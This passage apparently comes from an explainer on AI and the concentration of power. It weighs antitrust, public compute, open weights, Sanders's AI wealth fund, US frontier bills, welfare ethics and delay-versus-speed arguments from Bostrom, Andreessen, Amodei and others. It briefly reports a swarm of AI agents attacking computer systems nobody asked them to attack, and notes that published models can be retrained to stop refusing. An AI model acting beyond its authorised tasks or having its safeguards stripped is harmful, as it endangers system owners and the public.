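Competition law lets governments block mergers, break up monopolies and stop a company that supplies its rivals from favouring its own products, but it works slowly. The United States sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had broken the law and chose the remedies in September 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already asking chatbots questions. The judge refused to make Google sell its web browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors,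 a rare example of a court spreading data in the way Harari wanted.

Breaking up an AI developer would leave each part with fewer customers to share the cost of training. Sanders's plan could weaken competition because the government would own half of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and so would gain little when one took customers from the other. The bill therefore forbids the government to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, though government representatives would sit on both boards.

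Governments can also build their own data centres for universities, hospitals and small companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. At the end of that year, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 300 times as many. Researchers can use a public computer of this size to test models and train specialised ones, but not to keep up with the most advanced AI developers. CRS reports that Britain also launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026 to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. AI investment in the United States is close to $600 billion a year, or more than £500 million every ten hours.

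A government can support open-weight models at much lower cost, for example by requiring developers to publish the weights of any model they train with public money. Town councils could then run the model without a company's permission, but criminals could too. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests for help with a cyberattack or with making a dangerous virus, and can block customers who keep trying. Once a model has been published, someone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies.

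One compromise would be to release a model's weights only if it passes tests for dangerous abilities. But the most powerful models would probably be among those that fail, and they would then stay with a few companies. Better tests can't entirely remove this conflict between safety and spreading control.

### Could the state become the danger?

Government control of AI could create the concentration of power it is meant to prevent. Writing on the free-market website Econlib in 2023, the economist Pierre Lemieux made this objection to Harari's proposed regulator. He called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from robots instead of "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". Lemieux thinks the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments can share AI freely. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* focuses more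 on business, and on the risk that a government that owns shares in the dominant companies will protect them, and its own friends, from newcomers.

Lemieux's warning applies better to Sanders's bill than to the regulator he was criticising. An agency that tests a model doesn't control what the model does afterwards, whereas a government with half the votes and seats on the board might. CRS notes that in China, government investments in AI companies often bring a right to take part in decisions. But even a testing agency could abuse its position, for instance by delaying approval of a chatbot that criticised the president.

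Sharing AI models freely would not necessarily disperse power, though. A secret police force could use the same models and would still have its prisons. Also, few companies own enough compute to run AI on a large scale.

The usual answer to Lemieux is to divide power, so that one body writes the rules, another does the testing and an independent court can overturn their decisions. Sanders's bill attempts something like this. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from congressional leaders' lists, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in the companies. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

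If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, though, it could fill four of the seven seats immediately and control every vote. The limits on removal might not hold either. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though the law protected them with the same wording. Divided powers are a good reply to Lemieux's fear only where judges can make a president obey.

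Norway's oil fund is a safer way to provide public income. It invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it makes money for Norwegians without giving their government control of a national industry. But a similar fund would give the public very little say over AI, and a country that wants to be able to stop a dangerous project has to give someone the power to do so.

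### Laws and proposals by December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations for testing, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies.

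SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI gains new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Of the three bills, it comes closest to ending the race Harari describes. But most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, and AI could change enormously by then. None of the bills is mainly about who owns AI or who profits from it.

Roll Call noted that Sanders's wealth fund had little chance in a Republican Congress, and CRS warns that companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, though Trump could still veto their bills. Even proposals with support had moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Sanders also wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI kill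 switch, but Congress had no timetable for voting on either, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

AI companies have tried to shape their own regulation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop legally. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause had already asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. Their letter, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

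Some measures are already law. California passed an act in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but left the funding for later. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring and, with few exceptions, software that reads people's emotions at work or school. Employers there generally could not make staff wear an emotion-reading bracelet like the one Harari imagines in North Korea. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. But the AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security, and the treaty lets governments exempt such uses.

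## How should the danger be weighed against the benefits?

The obvious method is to add up everyone's gains and subtract the losses. In the earlier income example, where AI doubles output and labour's share falls to 20%, income rises from 50 to 60 for the bottom 90% and from 50 to 140 for the top 10%. Both groups gain, so welfare rises by any measure that depends only on how much each group receives.

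But the ratio of the top tenth's resources to everyone else's has risen from 1:1 to 7:3, which matters wherever people compete for something. Suppose both groups spend 1% of their income on political campaigns. The bottom 90% now spend 0.6 instead of 0.5, but their share of all campaign money falls from 50% to 30%. They probably have less influence than before, even though they can buy more food and medicine.

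Income is also an imperfect measure of well-being. Harari, comparing modern people with their Stone Age ancestors, told El País in July 2026, "We are a thousand times more powerful, but not a thousand times happier". Nobody can measure how happy those ancestors were, and the remark is less persuasive about medicine, since parents whose child survives malaria are surely better off. But it is a fair warning against treating economic output as the goal.

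### Three ways to judge the same outcome

Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. They usually assume that extra money does less for someone who already has plenty, and a common way to model this is

change in well-being = ln(new income / old income)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so a 10% rise is worth the same to a cleaner as to a banker. Take 100 people with equal incomes within each group. The bottom 90 gain 90 × ln(60/50) ≈ 16.4, and the top ten gain 10 × ln(140/50) ≈ 10.3. The total rises by 26.7, and most of the improvement goes to the bottom 90 even though they get only a tenth of the new money. But if both groups' incomes had doubled, the total would have risen by 69.3. A utilitarian would therefore prefer this outcome to having no AI, while thinking that it wastes more than half of what AI could have done.

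Prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are worse off, would look more closely at the bottom 90, some of whom lose. Suppose everyone in that group earns the same wage but 25 of them own nothing. Those 25 lose a third of their income, and their combined well-being falls by 10.1, while everyone else's rises by 30.4. A prioritarian would reject the outcome only if they counted the losers' well-being about three times as heavily as other people's. That seems a lot, since the losers started only about a fifth poorer than the rest of the bottom 90. Compensating them would also take only about 4 of the top tenth's extra 90.

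Whether anyone would pay that compensation depends on who has power, which is the main concern of republicanism, a tradition of political thought unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans believe people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one tomorrow. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* describes a similar contrast between "a sovereign citizen" and "a well-cared-for pet".

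A republican would not accept the rise from 50 to 60 as an answer if the top tenth can now decide whether it continues. But a ratio of 7:3 is not in itself domination, because a billionaire who can't bribe a judge, buy a minister or cancel anybody's benefits has little power over other citizens. The republican therefore needs to know how easily the rich can turn money into political power, which the income figures don't show.

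The republican view comes closest to Harari's worry about people who are comfortable but powerless. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much progress we should give up to protect everybody's political independence, such as how many more years it would be reasonable for a cancer patient to wait for a cure.

### The case for hurrying

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that most of them might live much longer if AI could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for someone who will otherwise die soon.

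His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everybody. Building it immediately increases life expectancy, compared with never building it, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%.

This average has the same problem as the total in the income example. Suppose only a tenth of people could get the treatments. Average life expectancy after a success would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so taking a risk of up to 77% would still raise the average. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives to end up with the same 40 years they have left now. Bostrom says his paper doesn't cover which countries or people gain most, so his result doesn't answer Harari.

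He argues that people who are worse off today strengthen the case for speed, because old and sick people can't wait, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. So prioritarians could object to how AI's benefits are distributed and still want them sooner. But his argument depends on the benefits reaching the poor, and HIV drugs took years to reach them.

When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the numbers, because the paper leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future generations. It considers only people who are already alive. Even on that view, a dictatorship lasting two centuries would matter if people lived for 1,400 years, because many of those alive now would have to live through all of it.

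### Is a five-year delay worth it?

Lock-in is a distribution of power that has become very hard to reverse, such as a dictatorship with an automated army. Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 unit a year, so a five-year delay forgoes 5 units. Lock-in would cost 0.5 units a year for 200 years, or 100 units. If the delay reduces the probability of lock-in by p, it saves 100 × p on average. It is worthwhile if

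100 × p > 5

or in other words if it cuts the probability by more than 5 percentage points, for example from 20% to 14%.

The result changes a great deal if future years count for less. With a discount rate of 3%, the present value of a yearly amount is

yearly amount × (1 − 1.03^(−years)) / 0.03

The loss from delay is now about 4.6 units instead of 5, but the loss from lock-in falls from 100 to about 16.6. Dividing the first loss by the second raises the threshold to about 28 percentage points, so the delay is justified only if it reduces the probability of lock-in by at least that much. The table gives the threshold under other assumptions.

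| Discount rate | Lock-in lasts 50 years | Lock-in lasts 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 1% | 25 points | 11 points |
| 3% | 36 points | 28 points |

Economists have two main reasons for discounting future benefits and harms, and both are weaker than usual here. The first is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, but lock-in could leave many of them poor. The second is that people tend to be impatient. That may justify spending one's own money now rather than later, but it is a poor reason to care less about someone born in 2126. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that person's suffering would count for about a twentieth as much as the same suffering today.

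Someone who can't decide on a discount rate can average the losses under each plausible rate. If 0% and 3% seem equally reasonable, the average loss is about 58 units from lock-in and about 4.8 from delay, so the threshold is around 8 points. The low rate dominates the average because it makes the possible loss so large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth and the risk of human extinction from AI, leaves out uncertainty about the discount rate. It still concludes that society invests far too little in making AI safe.

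Discounting future benefits can favour either delaying superintelligence or launching it sooner. In Bostrom's basic model, a 3% discount rate makes it better to wait longer, because the main benefit of AI is centuries of extra life and most of those years are far away. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, discounting favours launching sooner.

### What nobody knows

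All the other inputs to the lock-in example are guesses. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69, so a bad regime would last 200 years only if AI made it far more durable than either. The yearly loss from lock-in is just as uncertain. If it were 0.1 units instead of 0.5, even a delay that removed all risk of lock-in would not be worthwhile at a 3% discount rate.

The example may overstate how much people would lose from the delay, since they could keep using the AI they already have. If existing systems provided four-fifths of the benefits in those five years, people would lose only 1 unit. The threshold would fall to 1 point without discounting and to between 5 and 6 points at a 3% discount rate. It therefore depends heavily on whether most of the benefit comes from existing systems or from ones not yet built.

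The hardest thing to estimate is how far a delay would reduce the risk, if at all. Five years might be enough for governments to pass laws on automated armies and give people a share in AI companies, but they could also waste the time.

A delay might even help those already ahead. A ban on training more powerful models would leave today's leading companies with the best models and the most compute, and newcomers would lose the chance to overtake them. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, where a coup would be easier to prepare. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might itself threaten freedom. If a delay cut the probability of lock-in by 8 percentage points but these effects added 4, the net reduction of 4 points would be below the 5-point threshold.

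The rules of the delay therefore matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Slowing only the leaders would also spread power, because followers a few months behind could catch up. But the more companies and countries there are near the frontier, the harder it is to check that they all keep to the agreement.

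Bostrom prefers developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. This makes sense for preventing accidents, but it increases the risk of concentrating power, because during the pause a few people would have sole use of the most powerful technology in the world.

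### What Harari, Andreessen and others would do

Harari advises using existing AI in medicine and transport without racing to superintelligence, which assumes that delay does little harm. In a 2023 debate with LeCun, recorded by Grallet and Pons, he said that industrial societies learned from Nazism, communism and two world wars, but that after a similar mistake with AI "maybe there will be no way back". He had signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

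LeCun answered that printing led to religious conflict but also to science and democracy. He opposed a pause but wanted companies to deploy AI slowly and under public scrutiny. He recalled that Facebook once asked several governments to define acceptable content and that only France's responded. Harari took this as evidence that democracies need decades to understand a new technology. If Harari is right, a six-month pause would have achieved little.

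Marc Andreessen argues in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he compares letting people die for lack of AI to murder. About 170,000 people die worldwide each day, or about 310 million in five years. But faster AI would save only people whose conditions it made curable, and only once they could get the treatment. Andreessen is right that caution has victims, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

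Dario Amodei changed his position on AI regulation during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) rejected "doomerism" and recommended limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. It also warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). By June he considered the measures safety advocates had focused on, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, "not enough" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, 2026).

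In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

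His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian countries. Anthropic has committed to the first step. The plan mainly addresses the danger of losing control of AI. The second step could concentrate power further if the leading companies wrote the rules to suit themselves.

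Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but say that many company heads and their fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

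Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. If AI can find new drugs quickly but trials take years, they would look for ways to speed up the trials safely. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. For example, they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

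Their view is easier to defend for hospitals and schools than for wealth and military power. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but rising share prices can make an AI company's founders very rich long before that. An army that answers to one person could also replace its soldiers with AI without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it. Resilience would help only if it included courts, parliaments and armed forces that could resist such a person.

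### Facts and values

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Harari and Andreessen differ on how much people would lose by making do with existing AI. Amodei expects AI that improves itself to change the world very quickly. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents, and think AI is much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematical proofs, than at open-ended ones. If they are right, people would lose less from a slowdown than Andreessen fears, because the benefits would arrive gradually anyway, but a slowdown would also do less to prevent a sudden seizure of power.

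We can find out whether a disagreement is about values by asking what would change each person's mind. If Andreessen became convinced that a five-year delay would cut the probability of lock-in by 30 percentage points and still opposed it, he would be giving more weight to people who are sick now than to those who might live under lock-in later. The opposite test for Harari would be a delay that caused 100 million deaths and reduced that probability by only one point. Neither has said what trade-off he would accept.

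Andreessen and Harari might also value political power differently, and a forecast of growth couldn't settle that disagreement. Andreessen writes mainly about what people will be able to buy and do, whereas Harari thinks that people whom nobody needs have lost something important even if they live well.

### Does Harari have a good reason to stress the dangers?

Harari says little about AI's benefits in *Nexus* because, he explains, the entrepreneurs behind it "already bombard the public with enough rosy predictions", a line quoted in *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, Duncan's New York Times review. AI companies have far more money for advertising than their critics, and a historian can reasonably discuss what they leave out. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions, which suggests that the optimists were still winning the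 argument in governments.

The explanation has weakened since *Nexus* came out in 2024, because people in the industry now publicize the dangers too. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI companies had gained, "almost by accident". In September, *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) described workers at an AI company posting gloomy messages about human extinction, while opinion articles in major newspapers called for somebody to act.

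These warnings may be sincere, but they can also help the company that issues them. Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". A company that says its product could transform or destroy civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, and presenting itself as the responsible company to trust. A company can less easily present itself as the answer to Harari's fear that a few owners will have too much power. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but they have not promised to give up their control.

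Readers also can't get a balanced view by averaging what an enthusiast and a pessimist predict, because both may exaggerate how much AI will change. In the timing example, if the yearly benefits and the yearly harm from lock-in were both a tenth as large, the threshold would still be 5 points, because it depends on their ratio. But a delay would then do much less good or harm, and governments might have more urgent things to do.
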